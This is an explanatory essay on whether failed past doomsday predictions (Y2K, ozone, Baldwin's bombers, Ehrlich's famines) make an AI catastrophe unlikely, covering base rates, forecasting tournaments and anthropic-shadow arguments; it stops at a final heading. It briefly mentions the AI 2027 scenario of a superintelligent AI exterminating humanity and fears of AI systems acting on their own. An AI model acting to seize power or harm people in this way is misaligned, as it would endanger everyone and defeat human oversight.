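# "Doomsday predictions always fail": the track-record argument against AI catastrophe

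## Pinker's argument and the Y2K bug

The track-record argument is that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because past predictions of catastrophe did not come true. People have predicted the end of the world since antiquity and the world is still here, so a new prediction about AI deserves little belief.

The event in dispute is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. No such event has happened, so nobody can look up how often it does. Anyone who wants to reason from history has to pick a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and then find the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class. It is zero for past prophecies that the world was about to end, but at least 99 percent for extinction among all species that ever lived, a figure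 that Steven Pinker, the argument's best-known proponent, cites himself.

Pinker is a Harvard psychologist whose book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) uses long-term data to argue that human life has improved. Other writers draw the inference more bluntly. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a 2023 Reason article, Ronald Bailey recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell feared humans would go extinct before the end of the century and put the odds at about three to one against survival.

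### From subjective odds to a new Y2K

Pinker laid out his reasoning in a 2018 essay that he adapted from the book for The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper. He first argues that when an expert puts the chance of an unprecedented disaster at 0.01 or 0.0001, the number expresses the expert's subjective confidence, because nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He thinks fitting a curve to past wars or cyberattacks does not help much, because the few very large events scatter too widely around any curve to determine the odds of the next one.

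He then argues that these readouts are too high. People judge an event more probable when they can easily picture it (the availability bias), and they give bad news more weight than good (the negativity bias). Social commentators also have an incentive to be gloomy, because spreading fear makes them look serious and responsible, while staying measured makes them look naive. As a result, there have always been plenty of doomsayers. Pinker's list runs from the Hebrew prophets and the Book of Revelation to televangelists and men with sandwich boards, and he notes how many Western stories, from Prometheus to Frankenstein, end with punishment for technological pride. He says scientists and technologists are also prone to predicting doom, and cites the Y2K bug as proof. He sees annihilation by AI as a 21st-century version of it.

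*The Future of Progress*, chapter 20 of the book, cites the historian Thomas Macaulay, who conceded in 1830 that nobody could absolutely refute those who thought society had passed its peak. But he added that earlier generations had all said the same "with just as much apparent reason", and asked on what principle people should expect only deterioration when there had been only improvement so far.

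This reasoning is strongest as a point about evidence. If people predict doom in every generation, whether or not any danger is near, then a new prediction of doom is almost no evidence of danger. Listeners should keep the estimate they would have had without the prediction, which for most people is a low probability of catastrophe.

The argument makes three claims, which need different support. The first, that catastrophes are rare, is about the world and could be true even if nobody had ever predicted anything. The second, that people who predict catastrophes are unreliable, is a reason to discount their word but not any separate evidence of danger. The third is that psychology can explain the predictions without any real danger. If so, the predictions are not evidence of either danger or safety, just as a doctor learns little from a hypochondriac's complaints and still has to examine the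 patient. Only the first claim bears directly on whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and how rare catastrophes look depends on which past cases one counts.

Pinker acknowledges that the Y2K panic "does not mean that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms", and he treats climate change and nuclear war as real and unsolved. He therefore needs reasons other than the track record to group AI with Y2K, and he offers two. First, he argues that intelligence is not the same as a drive to dominate. Evolution bundled the two together in humans, but a designed intelligence need not have both. Second, he argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would hardly give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a system that brilliant would hardly wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings of its instructions. Whether these arguments are sound does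 not depend on how many past predictions of doom have failed.

### What people predicted, and what failed

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing a year as two digits. They assumed that their programs would be obsolete by 2000, but many were still running in the late 1990s, on mainframes and on chips embedded in other machines. At midnight on 1 January 2000, such a program would read "00" as 1900 and might crash or miscalculate. The forecasts Pinker summarizes include vanished bank balances, stuck elevators, planes falling from the sky, reactor meltdowns and missiles leaving their silos. He calls these the hardheaded predictions of tech-savvy authorities, and cites a speech by President Bill Clinton.

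Officials close to the work mostly made less dramatic predictions. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By March 1999, his committee was calling talk of the death of civilization greatly exaggerated but the problem itself very real, Baptist Press reported in *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, said in its final report that from September 1999 it had forecast few serious disruptions, if any, and no nuclear safety incidents. So whether Y2K counts as a failed prediction depends on whose prediction we consider.

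Pinker puts the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs at a hundred billion dollars, which is too low. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives about $100 billion as the cost to American government and business alone, and cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion.

Pinker spent that midnight in New Zealand, the first country to welcome the new year, and reports that nothing happened. But the Senate committee's appendix of faults lists some there: mobile computers in ambulances failed, a police computer system went down, and air traffic radars kept working but lost their interconnections. It also lists minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven North American nuclear plants, a failure in the ground station of a US military intelligence satellite system, $50 million in Medicare payments that arrived a day late,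 and 800 Delaware slot machines that shut down because they read the date as 1900. The committee could not verify each report or tie every fault to Y2K, and it found no serious disruption anywhere. It thought the list was far from complete, since companies and governments had no reason to publicise their faults. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, while reliable news services were reporting many there.

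At least one fault did grave harm. A hospital in Sheffield, England, had failed to protect its software, and it sent out 150 incorrect results from prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. Staff did not notice for four months. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four women wrongly told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with the syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The fault was harder to notice than a crash because the computer kept running while it produced wrong results.

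### Did the repairs work, or was there nothing to repair?

Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for the quiet night to a salesman of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that his product works. The challenge is fair, because we should expect a quiet night both if the danger was imaginary and if it was real but the repairs were good.

A calculation with invented numbers shows that the quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether Y2K had been a serious danger. Suppose someone in 1999 thought Y2K was equally likely to be a serious danger or a false alarm, and that repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing disaster if the danger was real. A quiet New Year should lower that person's belief in the danger from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.45 divided by 0.95). If nobody had repaired anything, and an unrepaired danger had a 90 percent chance of ending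 in disaster, the same quiet night should lower the belief to about 9 percent.

That is why Pinker's best evidence concerns those who did not prepare. He writes that many countries and small businesses took the risk of making no repairs and had no problems either. If that is right, their experience shows roughly what happens without repairs, and the danger did not appear.

The Senate committee said it found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Outsiders had known little about how automated or how prepared other countries were. Multinational companies had fixed their own foreign sites and pushed their hosts to follow. Many late starters did a great deal in the last two months of 1999, rolled their clocks back, or switched to manual operation with extra staff standing by. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that starting late had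 become cheaper. In 1996, repairing mainframe code cost an estimated one to two dollars a line. Automated tools later cut that to a few cents, and early starters had already found out which kinds of equipment needed attention. Even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country, the center's index of spending ranges from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a ratio of about 1 to 159. Cheaper tools could explain a good part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

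Better evidence comes from the cases in the Senate committee's appendix where some users of a product installed the repair and others did not. Merchants who skipped a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. Retailers who had not updated another payment program, ICVerify, could not settle their card transactions at the end of the day. In Kazakhstan, the systems that controlled air conditioning and elevators in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. The appendix also reports malfunctions at more than 15 percent of France's small businesses, which is hard to reconcile with Pinker's remark about small businesses that got away with not fixing the bug. These cases show that the bug was real and the fixes worked, but also that most unrepaired systems failed in tedious ways and their owners coped.

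Pinker is largely right about embedded chips, the source of much of the fear about power and telephone networks. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. The cooperation center found that even when such equipment had the fault, it often caused a wrong entry in a management report without interrupting service. But the center thinks much financial and business software would have stopped altogether without repairs.

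Both of these post-mortems come from bodies that had helped to lead the effort and had good reason to call it a success. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, looked for a more independent test in private companies, whose boards, he argued, would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Their spending shows that the companies believed in the danger, but not that they were right, since boards can share in a panic. Y2K seems to have been a false alarm about machines, while the warning about business software was sound and people acted on it. Nobody can now say exactly where the boundary lies, and the cooperation center itself concedes that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

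### The ozone hole and other heeded warnings

The ozone layer is a clearer case than Y2K. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Governments agreed to cut production of the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it. The ozone layer has begun to recover. Scientists measured the damage before the remedy took effect and then watched its cause decline, whereas Y2K had a single deadline and most of the repairs were made before it.

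The ozone layer never collapsed globally, so a careless list of failed doomsday predictions would include it. Pinker's essay instead names the ozone hole among the challenges that the world has dealt with, and chapter 20 counts saving the ozone layer as one of humanity's accomplishments. But he needs knowledge of stratospheric chemistry and computer code to separate this case from Y2K. A false alarm and an averted disaster look identical in a list that records only what people predicted and whether it happened.

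A defender of the track-record argument can answer that averted disasters are good news too. If societies keep noticing and fixing dangers, we have a reason to expect them to do so again, and Pinker does say that genuine threats are "problems to be solved". This optimism is reasonable, but it assumes that people act on warnings, so it cannot also be a reason to disbelieve them. It also depends on how closely the next problem resembles the ones people solved. The cooperation center credits part of its success to a deadline nobody could move and a threat that every country shared.

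### Torres's critique and Pinker's later statements

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, responds to Pinker almost line by line. Torres objects that Pinker moves between religious prophets and scientists, even though their warnings rest on entirely different grounds. That is a good reason to exclude Revelation from the reference class, but not Y2K, because computer scientists raised that alarm.

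Torres also checked the source Pinker cites for the claim that bias inflates expert estimates. The cited pages, from an earlier book, discuss terrorism and the statistics of extreme events but mention neither the availability bias nor the negativity bias. Torres adds that other biases push estimates down, including overconfidence and the observation selection effect, which limits the data people can see because someone must exist to see them. On Y2K, Torres points out that the New York Times article and video Pinker draws on are more balanced than he is. They describe much of the alarm as overblown but some of the concern as legitimate, and suggest that the repair effort may have overspent by 30 percent, which would mean that most of the money went to useful work.

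Torres had also written a shorter article for Salon, and Pinker replied to it in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019). He writes that climate change is real, while the AI threat is "completely hypothetical" and most AI researchers dismiss it. He argues that those who fear AI imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them, when even his food processor has a safety guard. His book had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking, but Zencey had since told him that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong", and Pinker concedes this. The psychological explanation therefore leaves open whether a given warning is true, and the warning about AI has to be judged on the direct arguments.

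The state of the technology in 2019 supported those arguments. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker called the artificial general intelligence that would displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and reported that many experts thought deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, had hit a wall. He noted that a translation network could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Language models now do both routinely, and deep learning has kept advancing. By 2023 he was objecting to how AI-risk thinkers reasoned. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a statement in which he accused them of starting from a couple of assumptions and piling one dubious step on another.

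The subject became a public quarrel in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. In the letter's subtitle, he grants that the dangers of AI are real and suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He had similarly warned in the 2018 essay that false alarms can themselves do serious damage. Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the topic had been dishonorable. In late November, Pinker was a guest on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). Its announced questions included whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from, both of which go back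 to the 2018 essay. The distinction between AI safety, which Pinker takes seriously, and AI doom, which he does not, is now more prominent, but his core argument has changed little.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, however, Pinker (2026) now criticizes forecasts with dates and numbers. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Another is Alexander's own estimate that the chance of AI wiping people out is between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that 2027, their most likely year when they published the scenario, was about six weeks away when he wrote. But the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030, so humanity's survival through the end of 2027 would not yet be another failed doomsday prediction. Survival after that would not count heavily against Alexander either,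 because his odds give humanity at least a two-in-three chance of surviving.

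## Coffee, famine and world war: which past warnings resemble those about AI

Pinker compared fears of AI with Y2K, another fear about computers. Around New Year 2024 the technology writer Daniel Jeffries compared them with fears of coffee, in a thread on X that drew more than 800,000 views. *AI #45*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reprints much of it. Jeffries says that coffee faced slander, legal attacks and religious rulings for hundreds of years, and that kings and queens regularly shut coffeehouses because they saw them as breeding grounds for revolution, until everyone got used to coffee. He expects predictions of the end times to fade in the same way as people use AI, and children to wonder in a decade what the fuss was about.

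Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the thread with the comment "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society", according to *Yann LeCun Tweets*, an archive of his posts. Around the same time, he shared a 1910 newspaper's claim that free public libraries were almost as great a menace as opium joints, and a 1955 claim that abolishing the typewriter would lessen the threat of war.

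Jeffries mostly predicts what people will come to think of AI, which is separate from what AI will do. People can get used to a harmful product, as they did with cigarettes, which were an ordinary part of life for decades while they killed millions of smokers.

Coffee was also a poor example. One reply in *AI #45* points out that Charles II of England, who tried to ban coffeehouses in 1675, was right that they spread information his enemies could use. In 1688 a group of English lords invited a Dutch army to invade, and his brother lost the throne. The journalist Matthew Yglesias objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that someone could have written the same kind of thread to ridicule people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone.

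### What one false alarm can show

Scott Alexander wrote a longer reply in 2024. He compared the coffee argument to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. He had trouble finding a better version. One candidate was that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another was that the world never ends, but those who warned of overpopulation expected mass deaths, not human extinction, and deaths on that scale do happen.

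On a more charitable reading, the coffee example reminds people of all the other moral panics that came to nothing, and so suggests that the one about AI will too. Alexander answers that people can just as easily recall dangers that society worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. The reminder would be useful only if someone showed that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could.

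The way people choose their examples makes this worse. If someone looking for reasons why Russia will win a war tells you that it has good tanks, you learn almost nothing, because every army is good at something. Likewise, anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one.

Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of tapping atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander used to find this story persuasive. He now thinks it can only refute someone who is completely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible, and few people are. The story gives no reason to raise an estimate of the probability from 5 percent to 50 percent.

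The track-record argument doesn't rest on coffee alone, and a long list of failed warnings is better evidence than one story if whoever compiles it includes cases without regard to how they turned out. The usual lists don't do this, and some of their entries may not be false alarms. In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 went through the familiar examples and found that many of the warnings had come true. Machines put textile workers out of work, books made people value memorization less, as Socrates had feared, and easier divorce led to more divorce. People now see these warnings as false alarms largely because they like the results or no longer share the values of those who gave the warnings.

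The essay asserts without evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and it concedes that the innovations did not bring every predicted danger and were worth having on balance. It also supports the case for AI risk less than its title suggests. A weaver and a factory owner could disagree about whether the power loom was a disaster, but no one would survive human extinction to see any benefit in it. If these warnings were accurate, they were accurate about the loss of a way of life rather than extinction, so they are poor evidence for either side.

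### Landau-Taylor's version

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, is the best recent statement of the argument. It considers only warnings that industrial technology is about to destroy civilization, so it leaves out coffee. In the 1860s, he finds, some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took little notice. Popular fear of a technological apocalypse began only after the First World War. Since then it has focused on new weapons, nuclear bombs, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI.

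Landau-Taylor describes a common life cycle of these warnings. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilization if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning up to that point is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, which requires much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original idea. The weak step is going from "possible" to "soon". Landau-Taylor thinks AI-risk advocates make it too, and that their surveys and quantitative models of when superhuman AI will arrive are feelings presented as calculations.

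This explains why a shoddy prediction of doom might become popular, so a prediction's popularity is weak evidence that it is true. Landau-Taylor claims no more than that. He writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he asks AI-risk advocates for a complete argument that justifies every step. That is a fair demand, and an advocate could accept it.

His list of failed apocalypses also includes at least one warning that people partly heeded, about pollution. He credits the cleaner air and rivers to scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, and notes that most wealthy countries mandated such improvements in the 1970s.

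### Baldwin's bombers and Ehrlich's famines

The interwar fear of bombing may be the most instructive case on his list. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior cabinet member, gave his speech *A Fear for the Future* (1932) in a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932. He opened by saying that disarmament would not stop war, and that stopping it was a matter of the will to peace. In the transcript at Speakola (1932), a speech archive, he then warned that any town within reach of an airfield could be attacked within five minutes of war breaking out, and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street. "The bomber will always get through", he said. Near the end, in the passage that Landau-Taylor reprints, he spoke of the next war, when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be".

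Other serious people shared Baldwin's fears. He reported that distinguished men in the air service wished humans had never learned to fly. Clement Attlee, a Labour leader and later prime minister, told the same debate that civilization would be wiped out unless nations restrained air warfare, and he proposed international control of civil aviation. According to a newspaper report headed *Discussion in the House of Commons*, Winston Churchill agreed the following March that air power might end either war or civilization, but complained that Baldwin had caused alarm without offering a solution.

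War came within seven years of Baldwin's 1932 forecast, and bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo. They did not always get through, since radar and faster fighters soon made it possible to intercept them. The war killed tens of millions of people, but European civilization survived. Baldwin's warning was wrong as a forecast of existential catastrophe, but he was right that people in 1932 had good reason to be afraid.

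Landau-Taylor counts Baldwin's prediction as a miss, and he has better reasons than the fact that civilization survived. He estimates that the Second World War killed around seven percent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin therefore misjudged both the scale of the disaster and its main cause. Even so, anyone who ignored him because predictions of the end of civilization always fail would have been right that civilization would survive, but unprepared for the deadliest war in history.

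The speech was also an appeal, in which Baldwin told young airmen that they could get rid of the weapon if their consciences turned against it. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) ranks it among the most misunderstood famous speeches. The airmen did not get rid of the weapon. People heard the warning and widely believed it but failed to act on it effectively, so it was neither a false alarm nor an averted danger.

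The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast was a much clearer failure. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and food production grew faster than population. Even if new high-yield crops averted the disaster, his forecast was still wrong, because he had written that the famines would come in spite of any crash programs begun at that point.

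Like Baldwin's warnings, those about AI concern a technology whose power is growing quickly, some come from people who build it, and they often come with proposals for international control. They differ in that Baldwin had seen bombing on a smaller scale in the previous war, and he feared what people would do with aircraft, whereas many AI-risk advocates fear what AI systems would do on their own. Warnings about AI most resemble Ehrlich's when advocates attach dates and numbers to a chain of assumptions. Neither case is similar enough to show whether the warnings about AI are right.

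### Putting numbers on the record

A simple formula shows how much depends on these choices. Laplace's rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next case will be a hit as

(hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

The added numbers represent our ignorance before seeing any cases, when we treat every possible base rate as equally likely. If none of 50 past warnings came true, the estimate for the next is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. With none in 1,000, it is 0.1 percent. But if we count three of the 50 as hits, perhaps because we decide that a world war is close enough to what Baldwin predicted, the first estimate quadruples to 4/52, or 7.7 percent.

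The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that each has the same chance of coming true. Lists of prophecies satisfy neither condition. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay critical of AI doomers, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. Taken at face value, 200 failures give an estimate of 0.5 percent. But the American preacher Harold Camping set one date in 1994 and two more in 2011, and we learned little from his third failure that we had not learned from the first two. The chances also differ from case to case. Landau-Taylor himself accepts that the destructive power of technology grows over time, and that we are surely closer to a technological apocalypse than people were in 1918. If so, a failed prophecy from the Middle Ages is very weak evidence about the present.

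Suppose people do sound the alarm about nearly everything, and equally often for safe and dangerous technologies. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, an alarm should then neither raise nor lower our estimate of the risk. Say that 5 percent of new technologies are dangerous, and that people raise an alarm about 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 80 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those set off an alarm, while 950 are safe and 760 of those do. Of the 800 alarms, 40 are justified, which is 5 percent, the same as the share of all new technologies that are dangerous.

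The risk has not fallen below 5 percent, though people who make the track-record argument often talk as if it should. An alarm would be reassuring only if people raised alarms about a larger share of safe technologies than of dangerous ones. If they warned about 40 percent of the dangerous ones and 80 percent of the safe ones, the risk after an alarm would be 2.6 percent. People may do this, but a list of false alarms cannot show that they do, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies. If they instead warned about 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 40 percent of the safe ones, the risk after an alarm would be 9.5 percent. Most alarms would still be false, but it would be sensible to pay attention to them.

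The 5 percent figure is invented. A defender can argue for a much lower one because catastrophes are rare, but that argument does not rely on the failed predictions.

### A partial test

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median expert put it at 3 percent, a gap that months of argument did little to close.

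Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so the tournament roughly compares that habit with specialist knowledge. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but in 2025 the institute checked the questions that had been resolved and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, against 24.6 percent for the experts. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

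Landau-Taylor objects to the leap from "possible" to "soon", but at least on the speed of progress, the people who leaned toward "not soon" made the larger error. However, an AI that wins at mathematics need not be dangerous, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters may therefore be right about extinction even if they were wrong about benchmarks.

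### The argument returns in the press

In the autumn of 2026, warnings from inside the AI industry brought the track-record argument back into the newspapers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, had written that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the remark and links it to a September CNBC story about an Anthropic researcher who had quit. Wennerberg accepts that such people are sincere, but thinks they fail to persuade because they discuss extinction calmly, when most people who believed those odds would be distraught.

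Others doubted the warnings themselves. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, wrote that every new technology brings an overblown existential panic. He cited 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" and feared that the monster would soon be in control. This is a better precedent than coffee because the fear is nearly the same. It supports Landau-Taylor's point that people tend to expect such things too soon. But those machines did little more than arithmetic, so we can infer little from their harmlessness about systems that can write software and carry out research. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype around AI and help the industry attract investment. That is a reason to be wary of what companies say about their own products, but it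 applies less to warnings from employees who resign.

The Irish Times has run the argument repeatedly in its column on words. *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) lists AI as a scare after nuclear war, the ozone layer and climate change. The summary of Patsy McGarry's *AI apocalypse?* (October 2026) says that dire predictions have accompanied every "so-called dangerous advance". McGarry had made the case most simply that April in *In a Word ... Doom* (2026), where he argued that humanity has survived radio, the car, the gramophone and television, so he is confident that it will survive AI. But surviving a technology is a low standard of safety, since cars kill more than a million people a year. Every technology on such a list must also meet that standard, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to write the list.

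## A supervolcano model: does survival distort the record?

Only survivors can write such a list, and the same problem applies to the whole track-record argument. In 2022 the political scientist Ryan Briggs compared warnings about AI with religious prophecies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. According to a reply on the same forum, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* (2022), Briggs said that many people have predicted that super-beings would transform or end the world, and that as far as anyone knows they were all wrong. The reply mentions that today's warnings may rest on better arguments, but its main answer is that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," because nobody would have been left to observe a correct prophecy of the end of the world.

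If this is right, the track-record argument loses its most striking evidence, the base rate of zero for world-ending prophecies. Anyone alive to check the record would find that rate however dangerous the world had been. That would not make an AI catastrophe more likely, but it would remove one reason for thinking it unlikely.

### Survivors and centenarians

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because people who died of heart attacks at 60 could not have been in the sample. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would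 be good evidence for the diet.

An observation selection effect occurs when cases are missing from the record because they left nobody to observe them. The problem came up after some people worried that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth or even the observable universe. A common reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth is still here. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that this gives "a false sense of security". Even if such events typically sterilized each region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask would live in a region that had escaped so far.

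They looked for evidence that our survival would not bias. If these catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached their part of space. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. From this they calculated, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes happen less often than about once every billion years.

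### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, expressed the problem as a formula. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, used the example of a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such a catastrophe has probability P in some past period, and that humanity survives it with probability Q. We can exist today in two ways. Either the catastrophe did not happen, which has probability 1 − P, or it happened and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is therefore

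PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković sets P, the chance of the catastrophe, at 0.5 and Q, the chance of surviving it, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, the catastrophe would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50, while the other 500 would escape it. That makes 550 planets with people on them, and only 50, or 1 in 11, have the catastrophe in their past. The true risk was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. If Q is 0.01, the factor is 50.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If the catastrophe always kills everyone, no one can find one in their planet's past, however common such catastrophes are.

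Ćirković concluded that the possibility of such events "completely destroys our confidence in predicting from past occurrences". In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the argument to asteroids, supernovae and other natural hazards. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of past catastrophes that nobody could find in their own history. (Philosophers use "anthropic" to describe reasoning about the existence of observers; the term is unrelated to the AI company.) They argued that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers.

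Toba is a poor example. Ćirković cites a speculative hypothesis that the eruption left only about 1,000 people alive. But *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that newer evidence makes such a narrow escape unlikely, and that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could kill everyone. If humanity's chance of surviving were 99 percent instead of 10 percent, the factor would fall from 5.5 to about 1.005. So even if the correction is valid, it is large only for events that would probably kill everyone.

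### A blue sky and two guns

Critics of the anthropic shadow agree that survivors, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their past than expected from the true rate. But they dispute whether survivors should therefore raise their estimate of the risk.

Toby Crisford examined that step in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) by imagining a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years, people who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, like Ćirković's survivors. But they would be wrong to correct for this. The rate affects the sky's color only through the number of catastrophes, so someone who has already counted them learns nothing more about the rate from the color of the sky.

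A blue sky is a reason to raise the estimated rate of catastrophes, because the people who see it may have had unusually few. It is also a reason to lower the estimate, because a blue sky is more likely on a planet where catastrophes are rare. Crisford shows that the two adjustments cancel exactly, leaving people with the estimate they would have made from the count of past catastrophes alone.

A defender of the anthropic shadow must therefore explain why the second adjustment fails when a green sky means death. One possible explanation is that our existence can never surprise us, since we could not have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that you are holding the safer gun is now 99.9 percent,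 whereas it would still be 50 percent if your survival were not evidence.

The statistician Jonas Moss disagreed in the comments. Moss distinguished between a bird's-eye view, which takes in every possible outcome, and a worm's-eye view, which takes in only the worlds where we exist. Moss argued that we are stuck with the worm's-eye view, so we have to treat our existence as given when we calculate probabilities. Moss also did not share Crisford's intuition about the guns, and warned that intuitions are unreliable in probability puzzles.

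Crisford answered by adding a second round, in which each player can keep the same gun or switch. A player who has learned nothing from surviving should be willing to switch for a trivial reward. But anyone who plans to switch must fire the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds, so their chance of surviving both is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 50 percent for a player who plans to keep the first gun. Moss was persuaded and withdrew the original argument, because it treated existence as certain when learning about the risk but not when deciding what to do. Moss still felt uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

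### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

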